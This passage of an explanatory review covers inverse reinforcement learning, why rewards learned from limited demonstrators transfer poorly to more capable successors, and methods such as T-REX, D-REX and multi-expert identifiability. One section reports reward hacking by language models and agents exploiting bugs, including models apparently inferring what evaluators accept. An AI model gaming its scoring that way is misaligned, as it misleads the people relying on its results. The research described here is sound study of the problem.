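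The low values in the grid came from missing demonstrations, not from an inferred dislike of diagonals, but the successor still wasted its ability. Similarly, a fireproof rescue robot that learned from firefighters to avoid burning rooms would leave people inside them.

### Workarounds and accidents that become goals

Li and colleagues also had people control a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along only one axis at a time, so they had to keep switching between axes to move diagonally. A robot that copied their actions took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while one trained with the new method moved along several axes at once and took 12 seconds. The slower robot had no learned reward, but a reward that favored the same movements would slow a robot in a similar way.

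In a blog post on what can go wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting his passwords and resetting them. A program that doesn't account for his forgetting might infer that he wants to reset them. A successor with a perfect memory would then keep resetting passwords for no reason.

A robot can also mistake an accident for a goal. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a person who uses a robot arm to carry coffee and can't avoid spilling at least 75 percent of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have held the cup upright, most of the alternatives it considers spill less coffee, so it concludes that the person wants to spill it.

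Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, if people always choose their best available demonstration, a robot that overestimates their ability can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it at worst learns nothing. In a study with 10 students, a robot that compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones learned better rewards than one that assumed the students could demonstrate anything. This counts against Freedman and colleagues' advice to assume a long list of options when in doubt, at least when the list includes something better than the person can do.

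### Missing prohibitions

Suppose a greenhouse stands between the porter and the door. He isn't strong enough to break through it, so he would behave the same way whether the penalty for breaking glass was 100 or zero. A reward learned from his behavior may therefore leave the penalty out. A successor strong enough to break through reaches the door in one step, for a learned total of 10 − 1 = 9. The ledge gives at most 8 and the path 4, so the successor goes through the greenhouse. With the penalty of 100 included, the true total is 9 − 100 = −91.

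An inherited avoidance usually can't make a successor do worse than the scored agent, because the successor can still do what that agent did. As its abilities grow, more of them go unused, but it still delivers the box. A missing prohibition can make the successor do far worse than the porter, because each new ability adds options that the learned reward may value wrongly, and the successor looks for the option with the highest learned value. As it gains options, its total learned reward can only rise, even if its total true reward falls.

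Schwarzer and colleagues saw a related problem in their robot experiments. When their labeled examples didn't cover all the places a successor might explore, the learned reward was sometimes wrongly high in places, and a successor could exploit that. More examples could fill those gaps, but more recordings of the porter wouldn't help, because none would show him breaking through the greenhouse.

### A weaker successor

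A successor weaker than the scored agent can choose something easier if it knows its own abilities and has the right reward. But the behavior of a strong agent that never has accidents, like the porter with perfect balance, doesn't show how bad an accident would be.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, use a grid where an agent can stop at a waypoint with a reward of 1 or go past lava to a goal with a reward of 3. Lava traps the agent and gives no reward, and each move has a 30 percent chance of going the wrong way. Suppose an agent that never moves the wrong way demonstrates this task. It would walk to the goal whether the reward for entering lava were 0 or −10.

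The difference matters for a successor with only an even chance of getting past the lava. If falling in carries no penalty, trying for the goal has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the successor should try. If the penalty is 10, the expected reward is 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, and the successor should stop at the waypoint.

### Why good predictions are not enough

Steinhardt and Evans are concerned with proposals to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach human values to AI systems much more powerful than any person. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano, who also led the early work on learning rewards from comparisons of clips, makes a closely related argument. Together, their case runs as follows:

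1. Many important uses of AI require better decisions than human experts can make.
2. A system can't make better decisions just by predicting what a person would do and then doing it. According to Christiano, a perfectly accurate model leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".
3. To go further, the system has to know which parts of a person's behavior are mistakes or limitations, so that it can drop those and keep the rest.
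4. Accurate prediction doesn't identify those parts, because the data contain people's actions and never their values.
5. A reward that predicts human behavior well may therefore be unfit for an agent with other powers.

Christiano supports the third and fourth steps by considering the easiest version of the problem, in which a program has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The program still has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considers this problem wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof supports the same conclusion, since every reward fits the table when paired with some planner.

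With limited data, a wrong model of someone's values can even predict their behavior better than a nearly right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the tasks lead to it, may do worse. The difference becomes obvious when there is a shortcut to the goal, because the first model predicts that the person will ignore it, and a more capable successor may have such a shortcut from the start.

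They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a task and does it on the last one. One program modeled her as planning well apart from random mistakes, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she didn't care about the task. A second program, which allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, never gave this a high probability. It did better because its designers had thought of the right weakness.

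Steinhardt and Evans argue that a program could watch people in many more situations, including ones with shortcuts, and still mistake what they value. Their example is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior in a wide range of situations, but he may smoke only because he is addicted. They think people tell these explanations apart by drawing on their experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a program.

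Another objection is that a program with the right account should predict finer details, such as how a student studies for an exam. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but note that simple models of word sequences long predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure. This example shows that a better explanation can predict less accurately, but it doesn't show that this usually happens.

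The argument is strongest for broad tasks. Christiano accepts that inferring goals can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is close enough. He thinks it probably won't work for designing a city or running a company. The argument also doesn't rule out using other evidence about what people want, such as their judgments of their own attempts.

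### Stronger agents with flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether stronger agents do more harm when given a flawed reward. It used nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote these rewards by hand, so the experiments don't show how learning a reward from behavior creates flaws.

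One of the traffic rewards was for high average speed, like the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired. With small neural networks, a self-driving car merged onto the highway, although this slowed the other cars a little. Only larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, which lengthened the average commute, although the true aim was to shorten it.

Pan and colleagues increased ability in four ways.

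| Change | Example | Flawed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Traffic | Rose | Fell |
| Longer training | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| More precise actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| More testing for infection | Pandemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

Five of the nine flawed rewards led to policies with low true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from smaller networks. The flawed and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, so a reward can look sound on ordinary behavior and still mislead a stronger agent.

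Greater ability sometimes helped. In another version of Riverraid, the flawed reward encouraged staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more. However, some agents earned a high flawed reward by finding a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

More recent tests use language models, and their results also vary. They measure reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models' results on tests they can see with their results on hidden tests of the same specification. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, though every model had a gap. Both weak and strong models did well on the visible tests, but the strong ones were better at building what the specification called for.

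*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in one environment, where visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size. The models that hacked the reward also showed measurable signs of working out what the evaluator would accept.

Training may matter as much as size. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, on the same tasks. R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in 13.9 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* calls this strong evidence about the effect of such training, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls it suggestive. "Suggestive" seems more appropriate for a single pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* also declines to infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models that differ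 in training, prompts and tasks.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures are a structural result of optimizing flawed rewards with capable models. The SpecBench results suggest that a more capable model's behavior depends heavily on whether its new abilities make the intended work or the exploit easier. A successor that can deliver boxes quickly without breaking anything has less to gain from the greenhouse.

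None of these tests used a reward learned from a less able agent. Researchers could learn a reward from a demonstrator with limited actions, then use it to train successors with more and more actions. If the successors' true reward leveled off as they gained actions, they would probably have inherited the demonstrator's avoidances. If it fell below the demonstrator's, a likelier explanation would be that the learned reward lacked penalties for some harmful actions.

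### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learned reward can also take a successor well beyond the agent it came from. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to find a reward that gives higher totals to the better ones. Most inverse reinforcement learning tries to find a reward under which the demonstrator is nearly perfect, but T-REX tries to find what makes one attempt better than another, which may still hold for attempts better than any demonstrated.

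The same research group then automated the ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes D-REX, which trains a copy of the demonstrator and makes it act more and more randomly. D-REX ranks the more random attempts lower, then learns a reward from the ranked attempts in the same way.

The demonstrations in both Atari experiments came from partly trained agents. The table compares the best demonstration's score with the new agent's average score in the best of three training runs.

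| Game | T-REX: best demonstration → new agent | D-REX: best demonstration → new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 → 3,336 | 2,216 → 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 → 221 | 59 → 95 |
| Enduro | 84 → 587 | 134 → 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 → 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 → −2 | 14 → −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 → 32,346 | 850 → 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 → 747 | 720 → 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 → 1,033 | 930 → 1,123 |

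D-REX also beat the best demonstration by 77 and 418 percent in two simulated running tasks. T-REX worked well with imperfect rankings. When online workers ranked the attempts, they ordered between 63 and 88 percent of the pairs correctly, and the new agents still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

The D-REX paper includes a proposition that, in some tasks, a learned reward can make the expert's policy the best one and still give equal totals to two other policies, even though one is much worse. For example, a reward of 1 for taking the path and 0 for anything else fits the porter's behavior. But it gives the same total for taking a longer road as for throwing the box in a river, so if the path is closed to the successor, this reward gives it no reason to prefer the road. Ranking the path above the road and the road above the river rules this reward out.

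Brown and colleagues also proved when a learner is guaranteed to beat its demonstrator. Let G be the gap between the best possible total and the demonstrator's average. The guarantee holds if

G > e + 2ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. The term e measures how far the learner's behavior is from the best behavior, in terms of the features that the reward uses. With a discount of 0.9 and a reward error of 0.1, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best total by more than 2 + e. A worse demonstrator leaves more room for improvement, provided that the reward is still accurate.

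These are strong results about overcoming a lack of skill, but they don't test a change of body, because the demonstrators and new agents had the same controls. D-REX might even preserve the porter's avoidance of ledges. A noisier copy of him would take the ledge more often, fall more often and rank lower, so the program could learn that ledges are bad. In Li and colleagues' pushing task, a related method that also ranks noisy attempts failed to learn a successful policy from a demonstrator with restricted movements.

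In Q*bert, successors also departed far from the demonstrations. The T-REX agent learned to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The D-REX agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Both tactics raised the true score, so they did no harm by that measure, but the demonstrations gave no evidence about whether anyone would approve of them.

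### How accurate does the model of a person need to be?

Hong and colleagues first found that a small error in the behavioral model can lead to a large error in the reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they could construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible.

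They construct this demonstrator by making the recorded actions far more likely while leaving the probabilities of nearly all other actions almost unchanged. Real people are unlikely to behave this way, for example by steering at exactly 31.4 degrees but hardly ever at 31.3 or 31.5.

Hong and colleagues then proved a more encouraging result under two conditions. The data must point to a single reward once the observer has the right behavioral model. The probabilities of actions must also respond smoothly to the reward, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This condition can fail even in a grid of nine squares, where going up may be best for low and high rewards but not for those in between. When both conditions hold,

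average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioral model.

The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities respond. The model's error is its KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probabilities, from the person's real behavior. If c is 2 and the model's error is 0.01, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.01, so a typical error is at most about 0.1.

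They also bounded the error in the behavioral model when people are wrong about the dynamics. The bound is proportional to the size of people's mistake, but the multiplier can be very large. It is 75,000 in the lava grid, which has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98. The errors in the experiments were much smaller than the bound allows, and small errors in the model led to small errors in the reward.

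A test with 10 people playing Lunar Lander gave similar results. The players often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then mixed its behavior with that of a near-optimal player to make models of varying accuracy. As the models got closer to the imitation program, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate. That position was the only unknown in the reward, and the test doesn't show how to find a good model of people when the reward is unknown.

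Hong and colleagues' bound is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny error about the dynamics can badly distort a reward. The bound assumes that only one reward fits, which excludes cases like the two porters, who behave identically but receive very different rewards for a fall.

The bound also covers only the numbers in the reward, not the successor's behavior. Hong and colleagues point out that some new environments greatly amplify small errors in a reward, so they could not guarantee good performance without knowing which environment the successor would act in. If the greenhouse's true penalty is 9.5 and the learned penalty is 8.5, the error is only 1. But a successor that can't use the ledge will value the greenhouse at 10 − 1 − 8.5 = 0.5, when its true value is −0.5. It will still take the path, which is worth 4, but if the path is closed, it will break the glass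 rather than stay at home for 0.

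## How can what is valued be separated from what the agent could do?

A small error in a learned penalty can cause a successor to go through the greenhouse, and more recordings of the same porter won't correct the error. An observer can learn more by watching agents that want the same things but have different abilities.

### A second porter

Suppose the observer knows that the path is worth 4 but doesn't know the rewards on the ledge. Let a be the reward for a crossing and b the reward for a fall, before subtracting 2 for steps. The first porter falls half the time and takes the path, so 0.5a + 0.5b − 2 is less than 4, and a + b is less than 12. This is consistent with a porter who gets 10 for each delivery (a = 10, b = 0) and with one who gets 5 for each attempt (a = b = 5).

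A second porter with the same goal falls only one time in ten, and he takes the ledge. His choice shows that 0.9a + 0.1b − 2 > 4, or 9a + b > 60. Subtracting the first porter's condition leaves 8a > 48, so the reward for a crossing, a, must be more than 6. A successor that never falls gets a − 2 from the ledge, which is more than 4, so it should take the ledge.

The same comparison works if the observer knows the pay but not how much the porters dislike ledges. The first porter's choice is consistent with any dislike above −1. The ledge is worth 7 to the second porter before subtracting his dislike, so his dislike must be below 3. A successor that never falls should cross if the dislike is below 4, so the observer can conclude that it should cross.

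These conclusions extend beyond the two porters because the ledge's value changes linearly with the chance of falling. Any successor that falls less than 10 percent of the time should take the ledge, and any that falls more than half the time should take the path. In between, the choice may depend on the exact pay. If a successor falls 30 percent of the time and falling pays nothing, the ledge is better when a crossing pays 10 and worse when it pays 7, and both amounts are consistent with what the porters did.

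If the porters' choices are partly random, the observer can work out the exact pay. With β = 1, the first porter takes the ledge 27 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. These frequencies let her calculate that the ledge earns the first an average of 5 and the second an average of 9, before steps are deducted. Only a = 10 and b = 0 give both averages.

### How different do the experts need to be?

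Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general condition for two experts. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, and that each expert maximizes it plus a bonus for varied actions. An observer who knows one expert's dynamics and whole policy can then write the reward as

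r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where λ is the size of the bonus and v(s) is the expert's value in each state. She doesn't know v, and any choice of v gives a reward that fits, which is the ambiguity from potential shaping.

A second expert with the same reward gives the observer a second formula for r, containing that expert's policy, dynamics and unknown values. Setting the two formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action. A grid with 100 squares and four moves gives 400 equations with 200 unknowns. One unknown always remains, because adding the same amount to every reward changes nobody's behavior. The observer can determine everything else if and only if 199 of the equations are independent. For |S| states, this rank condition requires the number of independent equations, called the rank, to be 2|S| − 1.

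Two experts with the same body can also be enough if they have different discounts and the dynamics meet another rank condition. But no number of experts is enough if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the agents do. A porter can't make it rain, so his choices never show how much he likes rain for its own sake. This gap is harmless if the successor can't make it rain either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which any reward that fits two experts leads to the best behavior in a particular third environment.

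With finite data, meeting the rank condition may not help much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second expert to their example of an agent that moves between two states without any control. The second expert has very slight control, which is enough to satisfy the condition. But the opposite of the true reward still fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With a limited number of demonstrations, an observer could easily accept this opposite reward, and a successor that had much more control and optimized it would do badly.

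The same problem arises when the two porters have similar balance. If the second falls 49 percent of the time, he earns an average of 5.1 on the ledge, while the first earns 5. An observer who underestimates the second porter's average by 0.1 concludes that crossing and falling both pay 5, so she sends a successor that never falls by the path instead of the ledge. If the second porter falls 10 percent of the time, the same error changes her estimate of the pay for crossing from 10 to 9.875.

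Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank condition with the angles they use to compare a single expert with its successor. In that comparison a small angle is good, because an error that doesn't affect one will hardly affect the other. Between two experts a large angle is better, because an error that fits one expert's behavior will conflict with the other's. The angle in the direction of constant rewards doesn't count, because constant rewards fit both experts. If the other angles are large enough and the learned reward nearly fits both experts, it transfers to any dynamics with only a small loss.

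### Choosing which abilities to vary

A robotics lab can easily change an object's weight or a table's friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore developed a method that chooses the dynamics in which the expert should demonstrate next.

The method measures information by curvature, which is large when a small change in the reward would noticeably change the expert's behavior. When a porter with β = 1 chooses between two routes, the curvature for the ledge's average pay is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that he takes the ledge. The curvature is about 0.20 for the first porter and 0.05 for the second, who nearly always makes the same choice. A trip by the first porter therefore gives more information, but only about the sum a + b, so at some point a trip by the second porter becomes more useful.

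A program can make this comparison for every available set of dynamics. It adds up the information from all the demonstrations so far, then looks for the dynamics that would add the most information where the total is still small. The calculation depends on the unknown reward, so the program first goes through the available dynamics in turn to form a rough estimate of that reward.

Villin and colleagues proved that, after a long enough warm-up, the largest loss in any of the available dynamics is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available, although the warm-up takes longer when there are more. Taking turns throughout has a weaker guarantee, because it can waste demonstrations on dynamics that add no new information.

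In a test with 100 random mazes, a version of the method with no warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach a loss that taking turns reached only after 100. The proof doesn't cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good. An observer who didn't know about the walls might have concluded that the expert had no interest in the goals.

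Villin and colleagues also trained on ten sets of dynamics, some similar and some very different, and tested the rewards on 1,000 new ones. After 100 demonstrations, the largest loss was 0.126 without a warm-up, 0.136 with one, 0.196 for using the sets in turn and 0.244 for learning from a single set. When all ten sets gave the same information, choosing among them made no difference, as expected. The environments were small, and the program was given how consistently the expert chose better actions. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

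### Watching someone learn

A person's abilities can also change over time. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) imagine an agent with two actions. One usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. If they are swapped half the time, the choice of action makes no difference, and an agent that knows this chooses at random, regardless of which fruit it prefers. An agent that is still learning may try the first action, get an apple and then repeat the action because it likes apples. Repeating the action reveals a preference that an experienced agent's random choices would not.

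Giles and Chan also built an environment in which an experienced agent would behave identically under four different rewards. An observing program learned nothing about the reward from 500 demonstrations by such an agent. The program became almost certain of the true reward after 500 demonstrations by a learner that usually chose what it thought best. In a more ordinary grid, learners were more informative than experienced agents when both made many random choices, but less informative when both chose more reliably.

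The observer benefits from this only if it knows that the agent is learning. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so each started with a probability of 4 percent. When the program treated a learner as experienced, the true reward's probability had barely risen after 181 demonstrations. A program that allowed for learning usually did well even if it got some details of the learning process wrong.

Giles and Chan see the failure as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. But rehearsal can also remove useful evidence. A porter who tries the ledge, falls several times and then switches to the path probably didn't dislike ledges when he started. An observer who sees only his later trips can't tell whether he did. The demonstrators in these experiments were programs with simple learning rules, and a person's learning would be harder to model.

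### Leaving out what the successor can't do

Some methods keep a mixed collection of demonstrations and decide which ones a new body should learn from. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, do this in four steps:

1. They record random movements by the new body in a simulator, and train a network to predict which action takes it from one state to another.
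2. They use the network to make the new body follow each demonstration as closely as it can. The closer it stays, the higher the demonstration's feasibility score.
3. They give each demonstration a second score for how much reward it earned, with an adjustment for where it started.
4. An imitation algorithm then learns mostly from demonstrations that score well on both.

The policies learned this way earned more reward than those from other methods in four simulated environments, and did better at avoiding an obstacle with a real robot. The method needs the total reward of each demonstration, but not the reward function.

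The network's errors can build up over a long demonstration. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the new body to stay close to the demonstrations. In its example, an arm with seven joints puts a book on a shelf by reaching either over the other books or around them. An arm with only three joints can reach over the books, but might knock them down if it tried to go around. The program uses feasibility scores to learn mainly from the demonstrations that reach over the books.

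Scoring demonstrations by feasibility helps a successor that is less able than the demonstrator, but does little for one that is more able. A successor that never falls can follow the path perfectly, so the clumsy porter's trips would get the highest feasibility score. Cao and colleagues assume that imitating the useful demonstrations is enough to learn the best policy, but these trips would teach the successor to stay on the path. Cao and Sadigh's second score would help if another porter had crossed the ledge, because his trip would have earned more reward. If nobody had crossed it, there would be no better demonstration to choose.

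### Learning from examples with known rewards

Another approach is to learn how to interpret a limited agent's behavior from cases where the reward is known. Schwarzer and colleagues did this with the robot arm whose unfinished gestures trained a successor nearly as well as the true reward did.

The network has two parts. One summarizes the task from a set of recordings, and the other uses that summary to predict the reward in any given state. The states labeled with rewards don't have to come from the recordings, so they can include an object in the air even though the demonstrating arm never lifted one. The gesture therefore only has to show which task the person wants, and the labeled states supply the reward for steps the gesture leaves out.

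Consistent mistakes did little harm. In some tests the arm reached toward a point away from the goal, or even on the opposite side, and the network learned to infer the goal's location from these movements. Random movements were harder to interpret because they gave less information about the goal.

When the evidence fits several rewards, the network learns to predict their average. Suppose half the path-walking porters in its training data got 10 for each delivery and the other half got 5 for each attempt. For a new porter who takes the path, the network would predict 7.5 for crossing and 2.5 for falling. A successor that never falls would value the ledge at 5.5 and take it. Taking it gains 4 if the new porter is paid for deliveries and loses 1 if the porter is paid for attempts. This is the best policy on average, but the network's prediction still doesn't identify which kind of porter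 the new one is.

The method can need a lot of data. One test used a harder version of the pick-and-place task, in which the arm circled a point away from the goal. When the network had trained on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labeled states each, successors scored 0.78, where 1 means reaching the goal. With 80 tasks and 100 labeled states each, they scored 0.02. In a simpler reaching task, the scores were 0.93 and 0.50.

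The training examples have to match the new demonstrator, so a network trained only on clumsy porters would probably misinterpret the choice of a sure-footed porter who takes the path because he dislikes ledges.

### Keeping what several bodies have in common

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) uses demonstrations from two bodies to find features that don't depend on either one. Two simulated ants with different disabled legs move their legs differently, but their torsos move similarly. A single encoder compresses the states of both ants, and a separate decoder for each ant reconstructs its original states. This encourages the encoder to keep information useful for both. The program then learns a state-only reward that makes new agents' compressed states resemble the experts'.

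The table shows how much true reward new agents earned when they trained on the learned rewards. The program had demonstrations from the first two bodies in each group but none from the third.

| Body | Agent trained on learned reward | Expert | Share of expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, legs 1 and 2 disabled | 2,714 | 3,312 | 82% |
| Ant, legs 2 and 3 disabled | 2,937 | 3,304 | 89% |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 3,369 | 87% |
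| HalfCheetah, rear leg disabled | 4,404 | 5,052 | 87% |
| HalfCheetah, front leg disabled | 4,359 | 5,499 | 79% |
| HalfCheetah, both legs working | 4,746 | 7,590 | 63% |

The reward transferred well to the third ant, which was about as limited as the other two. It transferred less well to the healthy HalfCheetah, which earned less than either of the experts with a disabled leg. Gui and Doshi explain that the reward focuses on the torso and doesn't encourage the legs to work together. Each demonstrating runner had a disabled leg, so the demonstrations contained no examples of two working legs being coordinated. Agents trained with the reward on the original bodies also scored below the experts, so part of the gap has another cause. Adding demonstrations from a runner with two weak but working legs would help test Gui and Doshi's explanation.

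Gui and Doshi's theoretical guarantee has a similar limit, because it holds only if the best behavior in the new body looks similar to the experts' behavior after compression. A capable new agent may fail this condition because it can do the task in a better way.

They also learned a reward from a simulated robot feeding two people, one of whom had tremors, and used it to train the robot to scratch an itch. The robot's average score was −3.8, compared with −1.2 for an expert and −10.1 for the next best method. The task changed while the robot stayed the same, so the result shows that the method can transfer between related tasks, but not that it can remove a robot's limitations from the reward.

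### Planning for a known successor

An engineer who knows where the successor will act can use data from that environment while learning the reward. Usually, the reward is learned first and then used for planning, so any error in the reward carries over into the plan. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) combine reward learning and planning into a single problem in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

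They calculate the reward from a table of values, q₁, that should satisfy an equation for the expert's environment. Let b₁ be the amount by which an estimate of q₁ fails to satisfy it. The distance from the estimate to the right answer is then

(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹b₁,

where γ₁ is the expert's discount and P₁ is a table of transition probabilities in the expert's environment. Close to the solution, solving the two problems together has the effect of adding this correction before planning. Small errors in fitting q₁ then largely cancel. Errors in the estimated dynamics remain, because the program has to estimate P₁ from data too.

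Hao and colleagues tested the method in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. They had 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes, without rewards, from another where patients responded differently. Solving the problems together reduced the average squared error in the predicted values of patient states from 83.38 to 6.74. But the reward lost through worse treatment decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, perhaps because many of the original errors affected the competing treatments about equally.

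Before using the method, the engineer has to resolve the ambiguity from shaping by fixing part of the reward in every state, such as the reward for giving no treatment. For the porter, she might fix the reward for handing over the box at the door. If she correctly sets it to 10, the ledge is worth 8 to a successor that never falls. If she sets it to 0, the method will attribute the porter's average pay of 5 to setting out along the ledge, which will then be worth only 3 to that successor, and more data won't correct the error.

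### Shared goals and missing abilities

All of these methods need information beyond one agent's ordinary behavior.

| Approach | What the engineer needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing experts | Each expert's dynamics and a good model of how they choose |
| Choosing the dynamics | The same, plus an expert who can demonstrate under new conditions |
| Watching someone learn | Recordings of early attempts and a model of how the person learns |
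| Weighting demonstrations by feasibility | A simulator of the successor and some demonstrations that suit it |
| Learning from known rewards | Many labeled tasks, with behavior from similarly limited people |
| Finding shared features | Expert demonstrations from at least two bodies or tasks |
| Planning for a known successor | Data from its environment and a correct reward for one action in every state |

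When an engineer compares several demonstrators, the most important assumption is that they share a goal. Suppose both porters get 5 for each attempt at the ledge, but the second gets an extra 2 because he enjoys ledges. The ledge is worth 5 − 2 + 2 = 5 to him, so he takes it. An observer who assumes the two men share a goal again concludes that crossing pays more than 6. She then sends a successor, which never falls, along the ledge, where it earns 3 instead of 4.

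The observer could discover this mistake by watching a third porter, who falls 30 percent of the time. If the first two waver, their choices suggest that crossing is worth 7.5 and falling is worth 2.5, so she would expect the third to average 6 on the ledge. But if he shares the first porter's goal, his choices will indicate an average of 5, and she will know that one of her assumptions is wrong.

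Ability and taste may often go together, since people who enjoy ledges probably practice on them more. Changing one person's abilities is therefore safer than comparing different people. The observer could put up a handrail or give the porter better shoes, and see whether he changes his route. Villin and colleagues' method has this advantage when the same expert demonstrates under all the chosen conditions.

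The demonstrators must also be able to do enough to reveal every part of the reward that matters for the successor. Villin and colleagues' bound for new dynamics has one part that shrinks with more demonstrations and another that doesn't, which comes from aspects of the reward that affect the successor's behavior but not the expert's under any of the available dynamics. Porters with different balance can show how much a crossing is worth. But if none of them is strong enough to break the greenhouse, they can't show the penalty for breaking it, and the engineer has to ask its owner.
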